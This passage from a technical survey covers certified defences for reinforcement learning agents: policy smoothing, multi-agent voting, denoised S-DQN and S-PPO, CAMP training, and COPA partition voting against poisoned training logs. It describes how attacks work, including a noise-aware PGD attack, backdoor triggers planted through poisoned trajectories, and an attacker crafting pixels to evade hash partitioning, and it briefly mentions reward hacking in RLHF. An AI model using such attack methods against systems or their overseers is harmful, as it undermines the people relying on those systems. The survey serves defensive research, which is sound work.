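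### Attacks measured by the ℓ1 norm

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers in the observations. *ReCePS* certifies ℓ1 attacks with the same Gaussian noise as before, but measures the gap with total variation distance, which is the hockey-stick divergence at λ = 1.

The paper prints this distance as 2Φ(B/2σ² − 1), where B is now the ℓ1 budget. That cannot be right, because it gives 0.32 for an attack of size zero, when the distance should be 0. The standard formula is 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. When the noise scale σ is below 1, the printed formula gives a larger distance than the correct one, so using it would weaken the certificate without making it false.

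Even with the correct formula, the ℓ1 certificate adds nothing to Theorem 1. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, so a guarantee for an ℓ2 budget of B covers every attack with an ℓ1 budget of B. For the example agent with B = σ, total variation gives a certified mean of 112, compared with 152 from the threshold method. A better calculation can't improve on Theorem 1 here, because changing a single number by B gives a perturbation of size B in both norms, and that is already the worst case in the theorem. More protection against ℓ1 attacks would require noise with a different shape.

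*ReCePS* tested the ℓ1 certificate on Cartpole, with σ at 0.1 and 0.2, and on Freeway, with σ at 0.03 and 0.05. More noise made the agents more robust until it began to reduce their reward too much.

### Attacks on actions

One certificate in *ReCePS* covers an attacker who changes the agent's actions instead of its observations. The attacker's budget is an ℓ0 norm, which counts the actions the attacker may change during the episode. Gaussian noise is poorly suited to a few discrete actions, so the agent instead replaces its preferred action with another at a fixed rate. In Cartpole, which has two actions, Mu and colleagues made their agents choose the worse one in 16% or 30% of steps, in both training and testing.

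Deliberate mistakes help because clean episodes without errors provide no information about how errors affect reward. If the agent errs in 16% of steps, its clean episodes already contain many mistakes of the kind an attacker would cause, so its reward in those episodes bounds the damage an attacker can do.

Suppose there are two actions, the agent succeeds in 99% of clean episodes, and the attacker reverses some of the agent's choices before the random replacement. At each attacked step, the probability of the worse action rises from 0.16 to 0.84, a factor of 5.25. One reversal can therefore raise the risk of failure from 1% to at most 5.25%, and two can raise it to at most 27.6%. With three reversals, a Neyman–Pearson calculation still guarantees success in at least 38% of episodes.

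These figures also hold for an attacker that chooses adaptively when to attack. The number of random replacements among the attacked steps has the same distribution whichever steps the attacker picks, much as the sum S had a fixed distribution in the proof by Khilji and colleagues.

*ReCePS* uses Rényi divergence here, which adds up over the attacked steps, and tunes its order β to get the best certificate. But for three reversals, even the best order guarantees success in only about 17% of episodes, less than half of what the direct calculation gives.

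The timing of the attack matters a great deal. An attacker that acts after the random replacement controls the final action completely. In clean episodes, the agent takes the worse action at three given steps with probability 0.16³, or 0.4%. Since 1% of clean episodes fail, every episode with those three mistakes could be among the failures, in which case an attacker that forces the mistakes guarantees failure.

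Mu and colleagues certified Cartpole agents against attacks that change up to 10 actions, and found that replacing actions more often made the agents more robust. Cartpole is an easy test, because the agent can correct a wrong push at the next step. A car that deliberately took the wrong action in 16% of its decisions would probably be unacceptable. Khilji and colleagues' controllers add Gaussian noise to continuous actions, which disturbs the agent less.

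### From one agent to a team

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share a single reward, and each acts on its own observation. Theorem 1 covers such a team without a new proof, because we can join all the observations at each step into one long vector and treat the team as a single policy. Each agent adds its own noise, and the certificate comes from 10,000 clean episodes as before. But the budget now covers the perturbations to all the agents together. If an attacker perturbs each of four agents' observations by norm b, the combined norm is 2b at every step.

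Theorem 1 does not certify individual actions, though. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) did this for teams a year before *ReCePS*. The team runs 10,000 noisy copies of the observations through its network, and each agent takes the action it chose most often. *CROP* averages Q-values instead, but Mu and colleagues distrust Q-values for teams because the networks are trained on the assumption that every agent acts well, which makes their estimates unreliable when some agents act badly.

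The simplest method treats the team's joint action as one label and applies the classifier theorem of Cohen and colleagues. This works badly for large teams. If each of ten agents independently chooses its most common action on 95% of the noisy copies, all ten do so on only 60% of them. The certified radius is then 0.25σ for the joint action, compared with 1.64σ for each agent separately. Computing a radius for each agent also shows which one is easiest to mislead. The smallest of these radii applies to the whole team, so no agent changes its action within it, even if the attacker perturbs all of them.

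### Many certificates at once

When each agent is certified separately, the risk of error adds up, as it does over the states in *CROP*'s tree search. A team of N agents needs N certificates at every step, each with a small probability α of being wrong. Four agents over 100 steps need 400 certificates, and with α = 0.01, about four of those could be wrong.

One remedy is to test each agent at the stricter level α/N. Mu and colleagues find this too conservative and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. For each agent, they compute a p-value, the probability of seeing at least the observed number of votes for the agent's most-voted action if that action's true share were one half. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the last position k at which the p-value is at most kα/N, and accept every agent up to that position.

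For example, suppose four agents have p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, and α = 0.05. The strict test requires a p-value below 0.0125, so it accepts only the first agent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses limits of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so it accepts the first three.

Benjamini–Hochberg controls only the expected share of accepted agents that should not have passed, which is weaker than a guarantee for the team, where every acceptance must be correct. The test also establishes only that an agent's top-voted action receives more than half of the votes. The size of the agent's radius depends on further confidence bounds, which need their own allowance for error.

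### Weighing agents by importance

Changing one agent's action may hardly affect the team's reward. Mu and colleagues therefore compute an importance factor for each agent, adapted from a method for dividing credit within a team. The factor is the Q-value of the team's current joint action minus the average Q-value if that agent drew its action at random according to its vote shares while the other agents kept their current actions. They multiply each agent's p-value by its factor before the Benjamini–Hochberg test.

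This step is hard to justify. The product is no longer a p-value, and a small factor lets an agent pass with weak evidence. An agent with a p-value of 0.3 and a factor of 0.02 gets a product of 0.006 and passes at the 1% level, although its votes are consistent with a tie. The factor also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward in the game by 100 would leave the best strategy unchanged, but it would raise this agent's product to 0.6, and the agent would fail.

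The procedure also drops the agents that fail and takes the smallest radius among the rest, so the resulting radius guarantees unchanged behavior only for the agents that passed.

### Bounding the team's reward

To bound the total reward, Mu and colleagues search a tree of possible games, as *CROP* does. At each state, the search follows only the most frequent action of an agent that passes its test, but the two most frequent actions of an agent that fails. It returns the lowest team reward it finds and the smallest radius along the way. That reward is supposed to be guaranteed within that radius.

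The published algorithm can miss the winning action if an agent has three or more actions. When it follows an agent's top two actions, it computes a radius within which those actions together keep more than half of the votes. But a third action can win with less than half. Suppose that the vote shares are 45%, 45% and 10%. The algorithm gives a radius of 1.28σ, but in the worst case a perturbation of 0.85σ gives each action a third of the votes. Between 0.85σ and 1.28σ, the third action can win even though the algorithm hasn't followed it.

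The table gives the smallest certified radius and the lowest team reward that the search found. VDN and QMIX are methods of training a team. VDN adds up the agents' separate values, while QMIX combines them with another neural network.

| Team and task | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers, 2 agents | 0.0117; reward 79.84 | 0.0221; reward 79.84 | 0.0309; reward 79.84 |
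| QMIX, Checkers, 2 agents | 0.0144; reward 19.96 | 0.0369; reward 19.96 | 0.0384; reward 19.96 |
| VDN, Switch, 4 agents | 0.0147; reward 19.4 | 0.284; reward 14.4 | 0.036; reward 14 |
| QMIX, Switch, 4 agents | 0.0173; reward −20 | 0.0233; reward −20 | 0.038; reward −20 |

The radius of 0.284 is probably a misprint for 0.0284, which would fit between the neighbouring values. In ten of the twelve cases, the certified reward equals the team's reward under a PGD attack. The exceptions are both for the VDN team on Switch, which scored 19.4 and 14.4 under attack at the two larger noise scales. The radii are all small, mostly between 0.3σ and 0.6σ, so some of these matches may be as easy to achieve as those in *CROP* at small budgets.

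Mu and colleagues conclude that VDN earns more reward but is less robust than QMIX. They suggest that under VDN one agent can use a simple strategy once another has learned a useful one. On Checkers, the second VDN agent did have a much larger radius than the first, while the two QMIX agents had similar radii. But on Switch at σ = 0.06, the VDN team had the larger radius, even after correcting the likely misprint. The QMIX team also scored −20 on Switch whether or not certification was considered, so its radius guarantees only that it will continue to perform poorly.

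The voting method also works for a single agent. On 200 steps of Freeway, it gave higher reward guarantees than the tree search in *CROP* for the two agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained. This fits the earlier example, in which voting certified a much larger radius than averaging.

A more recent study of teams shows how much smoothing can reduce performance. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), agents have to reach their destinations while an attacker tampers with their observations. Policies smoothed after training had a mean certified radius of 0.207, but smoothing any of the trained policies with σ = 0.10 cut the success rate without an attack to about 65%. The study therefore recommends deploying the policies without smoothing, which leaves the team with no certified protection, and uses the certificates only to check how stable the training has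 made the policies.

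## Can an agent trained under noise still perform well?

Certifying an agent's actions guarantees that they won't change under attacks within a certified radius, but not that the agent plays well. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) certified the actions of several smoothed Pong agents. Two of them had almost the same average certified radius, 0.0615 and 0.0619, but the first scored −21, the lowest possible result, and the second scored 20.4.

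All the guarantees so far depend on the attacker's budget divided by σ, so protection against an attack twice as large needs noise twice as strong. That noise can lower an agent's score because the network never learned to read noisy pictures, which training can fix. The noise may also hide something the agent needs to see, such as the ball, and training can't fix that.

### Smoothing a network that has never seen noise

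Sun and colleagues began with four networks trained without smoothing noise. One was an ordinary DQN, and the others came from robust training methods, including RadialRL and the method of Zhang and colleagues. They added noise only when the agents played, with σ = 0.1 in Pong and Freeway and σ = 0.05 in the Atari game RoadRunner.

In Pong, all four agents fell from at least 20 points to −20.8 or lower. In RoadRunner, the ordinary DQN dropped from 48,320 points to 29,640 and the RadialRL agent from 39,620 to 13,420. In Freeway, all four averaged 22.2 points with the same spread, despite having quite different networks. They had probably stopped reacting to the traffic and just pressed "up", like some of the Freeway agents in *CROP*. Three of them kept almost exactly this score under attack and had certified rewards of 19 or 20.

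Sun and colleagues conclude that earlier smoothed agents are unusable in practice. This is unfair to Kumar and colleagues, who trained their agents with noise from the start. The comparison shows only that smoothing fails when the network was trained without noise.

They also ran a fairer test, in which they trained an agent directly on noisy frames at the same noise scales. It scored −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway and 960 in RoadRunner, but it trained for only 300,000 frames. Wang and colleagues trained DQNs with σ = 0.1 on Freeway and one-round Pong for ten million steps, and those agents did learn to play.

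### Cleaning the picture before the agent sees it

S-DQN, the method of Sun and colleagues for discrete actions, keeps a Q-network that already plays well and puts a *denoiser* in front of it, a second network that turns a noisy picture into a cleaner one. Others had used denoisers in this way for image classifiers. Training has three steps:

1. Freeze the weights of the Q-network.
2. Let the agent play on frames that have passed through noise and then the denoiser, with some random actions mixed in, and store the clean frames.
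3. Add new noise to the stored frames and adjust the denoiser's weights to reduce a weighted sum of two errors.

The first error is the average squared difference between the denoised frame and the clean one. It weights all pixels equally, so erasing a ball of a few pixels would barely increase it. The second is the usual DQN training error, with the Q-value of the chosen action computed from the denoised frame and the value of the next step from a clean one. Erasing the ball increases this error whenever the ball affects the agent's expected score. Training took about 12 hours, compared with 17 for RadialRL and 40 for the method of Zhang and colleagues.

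When it plays, S-DQN uses a form of averaged smoothing that counts votes instead of averaging Q-values. It makes several noisy copies of the frame, denoises each one and takes the action that ranks first most often. In Pong, S-DQN scored 18.2 points with one copy per step, 20.4 with five and 21.0 with 100. A step took 0.004 seconds with one copy, 0.009 with five and 0.115 with 100.

The table shows how the noise scale affects an S-DQN agent built on an ordinary DQN. Each cell gives the score without an attack, followed by the score when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.03, or about eight steps on an 8-bit scale.

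| σ | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.0 → −20.8 | 34.0 → 0 | 45,180 → 0 |
| 0.05 | 21.0 → 18.6 | 33.6 → 6.8 | 47,480 → 0 |
| 0.10 | 20.4 → 20.2 | 34.0 → 28.0 | 39,200 → 620 |
| 0.15 | 18.8 → 17.6 | 26.4 → 25.2 | 16,860 → 4,680 |

At σ = 0.1, the noise lowers the score by 0.6 points in Pong and not at all in Freeway. The frames therefore still contain what the agent needs, and the networks not trained for noise collapsed because they could not interpret them. At σ = 0.15, the clean score falls in all three games, and in RoadRunner it is about a third of its best value. The results do not show whether a better denoiser could recover some of this loss or whether the noise has destroyed the details.

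### An attack that allows for the noise

Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. Ordinary PGD computes its perturbation on a frame without smoothing noise, which a smoothed agent's network never receives. At each PGD step, the Smoothed Attack of Sun and colleagues adds fresh noise to the frame, passes the result through the denoiser, and moves the frame in the direction that makes the network less likely to choose the agent's usual action. The final perturbation therefore tends to work for many draws of the noise.

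With perturbations limited to 0.05 per pixel, ordinary PGD lowered the S-DQN agent's Freeway score from 34 to 32, while the Smoothed Attack lowered it to 6.6. In RoadRunner, the agent scored 17,740 under ordinary PGD and 0 under the Smoothed Attack. Kumar and colleagues had suspected that their smoothed agents looked robust because the attack was weak, and these results make that suspicion more plausible.

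Sun and colleagues adapted a second attack, PA-AD, in the same way. PA-AD trains another agent to choose which direction to push the victim. It was the strongest published attack at the time, but the adapted version left the Freeway agent with 13 points, twice as many as the adapted PGD did. Since neither attack is always stronger, the table below gives the lower of the two scores, again with a limit of 0.05 per pixel. The smoothed agents faced the adapted attacks, and the others faced the originals.

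| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 → −21.0 | 34.0 → 0 | 48,320 → 0 |
| RadialRL | 21.0 → −21.0 | 32.6 → 21.0 | 39,620 → 620 |
| RadialRL, smoothed afterwards | −21.0 → −21.0 | 22.2 → 21.8 | 13,420 → 3,180 |
| S-DQN on an ordinary DQN | 20.4 → 18.4 | 34.0 → 6.6 | 47,480 → 0 |
| S-DQN on RadialRL | 21.0 → 14.0 | 33.0 → 32.0 | 39,380 → 11,220 |

S-DQN works best when it is built on a network that is already robust. It keeps a good score in all three games when built on RadialRL. When built on an ordinary DQN, it beats RadialRL only in Pong, and its 6.6 points in Freeway are well below what an agent could earn by ignoring the screen.

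Sun and colleagues summarise such results as an average over the games, with each score rescaled to between 0 and 1. Under PA-AD, their best agent gets 0.669 and the best unsmoothed robust agent gets 0.248. Most of the 0.248 comes from Freeway scores of about 22, so the real difference in skill is probably larger than the 2.7-fold difference in averages. But each score under attack is an average of only five episodes.

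### Continuous actions

S-PPO is the corresponding method for continuous actions. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a network to output actions directly. For each motor, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, and the agent draws its action from that curve.

PPO networks tolerate noise better than DQNs, so S-PPO has no denoiser. The agent runs the network on many noisy copies of the observation and takes the medians of the output means and standard deviations. A few extreme outputs hardly change a median, so this takes fewer copies than averaging would. S-PPO uses these medians both when the agent gathers experience and when PPO updates the network, so the network learns to act well as part of a smoothed agent. After training, the agent stops sampling its actions and uses the median of the means instead.

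The main tests used Walker and Hopper, two simulated walking robots, with σ = 0.2 and attacks that could change each number in the observation by up to 0.075. PPO's results vary a lot between training runs, so Sun and colleagues trained 15 agents with each method and reported the median agent. The table gives the reward without an attack and the lowest reward under four attacks.

| Agent | Walker | Hopper |
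|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 4,301 → 275 | 3,321 → 695 |
| S-PPO | 4,552 → 944 | 3,583 → 995 |
| PPO with the training of Zhang and colleagues | 4,329 → 718 | 2,772 → 1,087 |
| The same, smoothed afterwards | 4,290 → 717 | 2,354 → 1,059 |
| S-PPO with the training of Zhang and colleagues | 4,566 → 4,026 | 2,894 → 1,523 |

As with S-DQN, smoothing helped most when combined with another defence. On its own, S-PPO did no better under attack than some robustly trained agents without smoothing. In Humanoid, a harder walking task, plain S-PPO earned a reward of 6,956 without an attack, but only 265 under the PA-AD attack.

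Some of the attacks also failed, which makes agents look safer than they are. One of the four trains an adversary to find the most harmful perturbations, yet one S-PPO agent earned more reward on Walker under this attack (5,010) than without any attack (4,897). The true worst-case reward for these agents may be far below the measured worst case.

### What is proven about S-DQN and S-PPO

All the scores so far are measurements. Sun and colleagues also give three certificates, for different things and against much smaller attacks.

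The first is a certified radius for each S-DQN action, calculated by applying the classifier formula to the vote shares of the two leading actions. With 100 noisy copies, the RadialRL version had average radii of 0.104 in Pong, 0.113 in Freeway and 0.058 in RoadRunner. After allowing for sampling error, the largest radius that 100 copies can certify is 1.16σ, which requires a unanimous vote and equals 0.116 in Pong and Freeway and 0.058 in RoadRunner. The votes must therefore have been nearly unanimous, and more copies would have certified larger radii. Agents that averaged Q-values as in *CROP* mostly got a radius of zero in this comparison, partly because *CROP* was designed for 10,000 copies.

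As in *CROP*, the radius assumes that the agent knows each action's exact share of the votes. This assumption matters more here because the published Pong score of 20.4 matches the test with five copies, and five votes can easily pick the wrong action. Suppose one action gets 95% of the votes and another gets 5%, which gives a radius of 1.64σ. A perturbation of 1.2σ could lower the first action's share to 67%. That action would still be guaranteed to win the exact vote, but an agent with five copies would choose the other one about 20% of the time.

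S-PPO's certificate limits how far a perturbation can move its continuous actions. If the perturbation has norm b, each coordinate of the smoothed action stays between the Φ(−b/σ) and Φ(b/σ) percentiles of its values on noisy copies of the clean observation. For σ = 0.2 and b = 0.1, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The width of this range depends on the network, and it was narrower with S-PPO than with smoothing after training in 11 of the 12 comparisons that Sun and colleagues report.

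The third certificate applies the percentile bound of *CROP* to the median total reward. As before, Theorem 1 extends it to adaptive attackers. Sun and colleagues estimate the bound from 1,000 episodes, drawing noise once per step. The certified reward therefore applies to the network under policy smoothing, whereas the scores under attack come from an agent that votes or takes medians.

Over 2,500 steps of Pong, the S-DQN agent built on an ordinary DQN had a certified median of 18 with a per-step budget of 0.001 and 14 with a budget of 0.005. Kumar and colleagues had found no useful certificate for the full game. Over 1,000 steps of Walker with a per-step budget of 0.01, S-PPO trained with Zhang and colleagues' method had a certified median of 4,420. Smoothing the same kind of agent only after training gave 1,839.

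The RoadRunner certificates are less reliable. At a per-step budget of 0.005, the combined norm B over 2,500 steps is 0.25, or five times the noise scale σ. The median under attack is then guaranteed to be at least the score that the agent exceeds in all but about three of every ten million clean episodes. The published bound of 18,001 is practically the lowest score in the sample, and supporting it with 95% confidence would take about ten million episodes. The method wrongly subtracts the sampling margin from the median before shifting by B/σ, although the uncertainty lies in the rare percentile that the shift produces. With 1,000 episodes, certificates for the median are sound up to a combined norm of about 2.7σ at best. The Pong and Freeway results stay below this limit, but the RoadRunner results exceed it once the per-step budget reaches 0.003.

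The proven attack budgets are also much smaller than the tested ones. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by 0.05 gives a norm of 4.2, which is 840 times the largest per-step budget in the Pong certificate. S-DQN's good scores at that strength were measured against two attacks and are not backed by a proof.

### Turning the radius into a training objective

Sun and colleagues left the use of certificates in training to future work. Wang and colleagues took up this idea about half a year later with CAMP (certified-radius-maximising policy training), a method for training DQNs for policy smoothing. Ordinary noise training teaches the agent to score well on noisy observations, and a larger certificate is only a side effect.

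The certified radius here applies to a whole episode and is the largest budget B at which the certified mean reward stays above a chosen target. Finding it takes thousands of games and a search over B, neither of which provides a gradient that could improve the network. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the radius with simpler quantities.

They start with a radius that needs only the mean reward in noisy episodes. If total rewards lie between J_min and J_max, the mean stays above a target ξ for every attack with a norm up to

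σ · [Φ⁻¹((mean − J_min)/(J_max − J_min)) − Φ⁻¹((ξ − J_min)/(J_max − J_min))].

For the earlier example agent, this formula guarantees a mean reward of at least 100 for perturbations up to 1.60σ, compared with 1.80σ using the full distribution of rewards. The simpler radius is still valid, and it grows with the mean reward.

This still requires whole games, so the next move is to single steps. An attack can only reduce the reward by changing an action, and the radius within which an action is safe grows with the gap between the two highest Q-values, as in *CROP*. CAMP's training penalty uses just this gap, measured on one noisy observation:

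λ · max(0, η − (Q₁ − Q₂)).

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the two highest Q-values, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and η is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current batch of training data. If η is 1 and the gap is 0.2, the penalty is 0.8λ. Computing the penalty requires no extra games or averaging over copies.

These steps motivate the penalty but do not prove that reducing it enlarges the certificate. Under policy smoothing, the reward depends only on which action ranks first on each noisy observation. Multiplying every Q-value by ten would widen all the gaps but leave every action, and hence the certificate, unchanged. A wider gap helps only if it makes the ranking less likely to change. As evidence that the penalty works, Wang and colleagues offer the smallest gap over 10,000 Cartpole games, which was zero for ordinary noise training and never more than 0.0002 for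 CAMP. Where its gap was smallest, the CAMP agent was therefore almost as easy to mislead as the agent trained with ordinary noise.

However, none of this affects the validity of the final guarantee, which Wang and colleagues compute exactly as Kumar and colleagues did. Even if the penalty were useless, the certificates would still be true, though small.

### A second network to keep training stable

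Adding the penalty directly to DQN training caused problems because the penalty raises the highest Q-value at each step. A DQN uses that value to learn the values of the previous step, so the inflation spreads to earlier steps in the game.

CAMP uses two networks to keep the values inflated by the penalty out of the learning targets. The reference network learns Q-values from noisy observations as usual, without the penalty. The primary network learns to copy the reference network's preferences among the actions, which a standard formula turns into probabilities, and does not learn from rewards. The penalty widens the gap between the primary network's own two best actions. In the simpler tasks, the two networks take turns playing and store their experience separately. For Atari, Wang and colleagues first train the reference network for ten million steps, then freeze it and train a copy as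 the primary network for another million.

The same idea has appeared in the training of language models from human feedback. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compute a radius for each answer, which is the smallest change in the scoring model's parameters that would switch the answer from above average to below, or the reverse. They give answers with a small radius less weight in training.

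### How much certified reward CAMP gains

Wang and colleagues compared CAMP with ordinary noise training on Cartpole, Highway and three Atari games (one-round Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist). They also tried NoisyNet, which did worse than noise training. CAMP's largest gain was in the version of Cartpole with five frames per observation, where at σ = 0.4 it doubled the certified mean reward for episode budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. It also gave clearly higher certificates in Highway at every noise scale.

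The gains were smaller when the agent's input was screen images. With σ at 0.05 and 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, they were most visible for episode budgets between 0.04 and 0.25 in one-round Pong, between 0.15 and 0.4 in Freeway, and up to 0.3 in Bank Heist.

Training took about twice as long in most tasks, such as 28 GPU hours instead of 13 for Pong. In the Atari games, the primary network trains for a million more steps than the noise-trained baseline, and Wang and colleagues report no baseline with the same extra training. They also note that their noise-trained agents gave different results from those of Kumar and colleagues, perhaps because the software library and pixel scaling were different. DQN training is unstable enough that, in the instructions published with their code, they warn that agents vary in quality from one graphics card to another. This instability is unlikely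 to explain a twofold gain, but it might explain some of the small Atari gains.

Under attack, CAMP agents usually kept more reward than noise-trained ones. In Highway, noise-trained agents lost much of their reward at episode budgets of 0.4 and above, while CAMP agents trained with noise were unaffected. These measurements are less trustworthy than the certificates because the attack starts using its budget at the first step instead of saving it for critical moments. The published algorithm also computes each perturbation on an observation without smoothing noise, the same flaw that made ordinary PGD weak against S-DQN.

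### Reward under noise or a larger certificate?

S-DQN is mainly an attempt to recover the score that noise takes away, while CAMP tries to raise the proven bound.

| | S-DQN | CAMP |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | a denoiser in front of a fixed Q-network | the Q-network itself |
| Noise during play | several copies vote | one draw per step |
| Certified reward | median, from 1,000 episodes | mean, from 10,000 episodes |
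| Main baseline | networks smoothed after training | networks trained with noise |
| Atari tasks | full Pong, Freeway, RoadRunner | one-round Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist |

Wang and colleagues mention S-DQN but did not test CAMP against it. The published certificates don't show which is better, because they bound different quantities in different versions of the games. CAMP was tested against the harder baseline and used a sounder statistical method. S-DQN's gains were larger on screen images, where CAMP's were modest. The two could probably be combined, since CAMP's penalty needs only Q-values on noisy observations and could also be used to train a denoiser. Of these methods, only S-PPO handles continuous actions.

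For any of these agents, the guarantee holds only while the noise is on. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, the path-finding policies that performed best with the noise off came from two training methods that combine attacks with smoothing. Their certified radii were nearly as large as those of policies smoothed after training, and much larger than those of ordinary PPO. Without noise, they had a high success rate and good scores under attack, but adding the noise hurt them as much as it hurt the other policies.

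## How can voting among policies protect an agent from poisoned training data?

All the attacks so far happen after training, when someone tampers with what an agent observes or does. An attacker can also tamper with the training data, which is known as *poisoning*. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) present what they describe as the first certified defence against poisoning for agents that learn from logged data. They split the data into parts, train a separate policy on each part and let the policies vote on every action. An attacker who changes a few records can then corrupt only a few of the policies.

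COPA is related to policy smoothing but is not a form of it, because it adds no noise to the data, observations or actions. Its voting comes from a defence for image classifiers by Levine and Feizi, two of the three inventors of policy smoothing. Its method for bounding the total reward comes from *CROP*.

### Learning from records that someone may have changed

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a log of earlier play without interacting with the environment. The log consists of *trajectories*, each of which records the state, action, reward and next state for every step of one episode. This avoids expensive trial and error, but whoever trains the agent has to trust the log.

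Suppose an attacker adds a few trajectories to the training log of a driving game, and in them changing lanes without looking earns a huge reward. A DQN trained on this log may overrate that action. Poisoning can also plant a *backdoor*, which leaves the agent behaving normally until a particular mark appears in its observations. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 study that planted backdoors in reinforcement learning agents, and a 2021 proof that, in a simplified class of environments, offline training is strictly harder to protect from poisoning than training by play. According to *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), most guarantees against general poisoning in this field have been theoretical results for such simplified settings.

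Adding noise to the observations during play does not protect an agent from poisoned training data. Theorem 1 of Kumar and colleagues still holds for a poisoned network, but if the agent has learned to lose, the certified reward will be low. The noise is also unlikely to help against a backdoor triggered by a visible mark. A white square of 5 by 5 pixels on a black background has an ℓ2 norm of 5, far larger than the changes policy smoothing can usually certify against in a game played from the screen.

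### A vote among classifiers

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training image to one of k parts, trains one classifier on each part and returns the label with the most votes. Adding or removing an image changes only one part, so it changes at most one classifier and one vote.

This works only if the picture alone determines which part it goes into. If the designer dealt the pictures out in order, one extra picture at the front would move all the others to different parts and could change every classifier. Levine and Feizi therefore use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each picture into a number. They add up the pixel values, divide by k, and use the remainder to choose the part. They also sort the pictures within each part and fix the random seeds, so the same part always produces the same classifier. The certificate then has no confidence level,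 because the votes can be counted exactly instead of estimated from samples.

Partition voting grew out of a form of smoothing that Levine and Feizi had used to certify classifiers against attacks on a few pixels. They hid most of the pixels at random in many copies of each image and took a vote over the copies. Partition voting similarly hides most of the training set from each classifier, but it uses fixed parts instead of random ones. Other researchers had added Gaussian noise to the training images, which gave very small certificates. On a set of 13,007 handwritten digits, the largest certificate covered a change amounting to only 2 pixels across the whole set.

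Voting can be accurate even when each voter is weak. Levine and Feizi split MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, into 3,000 parts of about 20 pictures each. A classifier trained on one part was right only 50% of the time, but the vote was right 93% of the time. For at least half of the test pictures, the vote was correct and certified against 509 added or removed training pictures.

Harder tasks need more data per voter. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs, splitting the data into 50 parts gave 70% accuracy and a median certificate of 9. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56% and the median certificate to 5. The certificate cannot exceed half the number of voters, so adding parts raises this limit, but each classifier then learns from fewer photographs and the votes become more divided. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite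 Aggregation* (2022) later obtained larger certificates for classifiers by using each photograph in several parts.

### Fifty policies choose one action

Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to whole trajectories. For Atari games, they add up the pixel values in all the frames of a trajectory, divide by the number of parts, u, and use the remainder to choose which part the trajectory goes into. In the driving simulation Highway, the states are lists of positions and speeds, so they first convert each number to an integer. They then train one *subpolicy* on each part with an ordinary algorithm such as DQN.

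The simplest voting rule is per-state partition aggregation, or PARL. Each subpolicy votes for its preferred action in the current state, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. The agent breaks ties using a fixed order of the actions.

The poisoning size K is the number of trajectories the attacker adds plus the number removed. Replacing one trajectory counts as 2, because the old one disappears from one part and the new one may land in another. A poisoning size of 7 therefore covers seven added trajectories, or three replacements and one addition.

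Suppose the winning action has n₁ votes and its strongest rival has n₂. Corrupting one subpolicy can move a vote from the winner to the rival, which narrows the gap by 2. The agent's action is therefore stable for every poisoning size up to

(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down,

after subtracting 1 from the gap if the rival would win a tie.

Suppose 50 subpolicies give 30 votes to the first action, 15 to the second and 5 to the third, and ties go to the first action. The formula gives (30 − 15)/2 = 7.5, so the action is stable up to K = 7. The table shows the most an attacker can do at several poisoning sizes.

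| K | Action the attacker wants | Votes after the attack | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | second | 23, 22, 5 | first |
| 8 | second | 22, 23, 5 | second |
| 8 | third | 22, 15, 13 | first |
| 12 | third | 18, 15, 17 | first |
| 13 | third | 17, 15, 18 | third |

At K = 8, the second action becomes possible but the third does not. The reward bound depends on this because the search must include every action an attacker could cause.

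It is not enough to compare an action with the current winner. Wu and colleagues give an example with votes of 10, 9 and 1 and a poisoning size of 5. Moving five votes from the first action to the third would leave 5, 9 and 6, so the second action would win. To win, the third action must overtake both rivals, which takes more than five corrupted subpolicies. An action a is possible exactly when

Σ max(n_{a′} − n_a − K + t_{a′}, 0) ≤ K,

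where the sum runs over all actions a′, and t_{a′} is 1 if a′ would win a tie against a and 0 otherwise. The left side is the number of votes that the rivals must lose after action a has gained K votes.

The certificate holds regardless of what the fake trajectories contain or how a corrupted subpolicy behaves. Ten fake trajectories in the same part affect only one vote, but an attacker who knows the hash function can adjust the trajectories' pixels so that they are assigned to ten different parts.

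The designer can use the certificate without knowing whether the log is clean. If the votes give a stable size of seven, and nobody has added or removed more than seven trajectories, then the clean log would have led to the same action in this state. The agent can compute the stable size at every step during play. The guarantee holds even if the state contains a backdoor's mark. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects classifiers against backdoors, provided that the mark would not fool models trained on clean data.

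### Letting recent states vote

When the subpolicies are evenly split, a single fake trajectory can decide the action. Wu and colleagues try to strengthen such decisions by also counting votes from the preceding states, assuming that the right action often stays the same for several steps.

Temporal partition aggregation, or TPARL, adds up the votes over the last W states. Each subpolicy now has W votes, so corrupting it can do more damage. If a subpolicy votes for the winner x times and for a given rival y times, an attacker can remove the winner's x votes and give the rival the other W − y, which reduces the winner's lead over that rival by x + W − y. The certificate is the number of subpolicies an attacker can corrupt, starting with the most damaging, without changing the winner.

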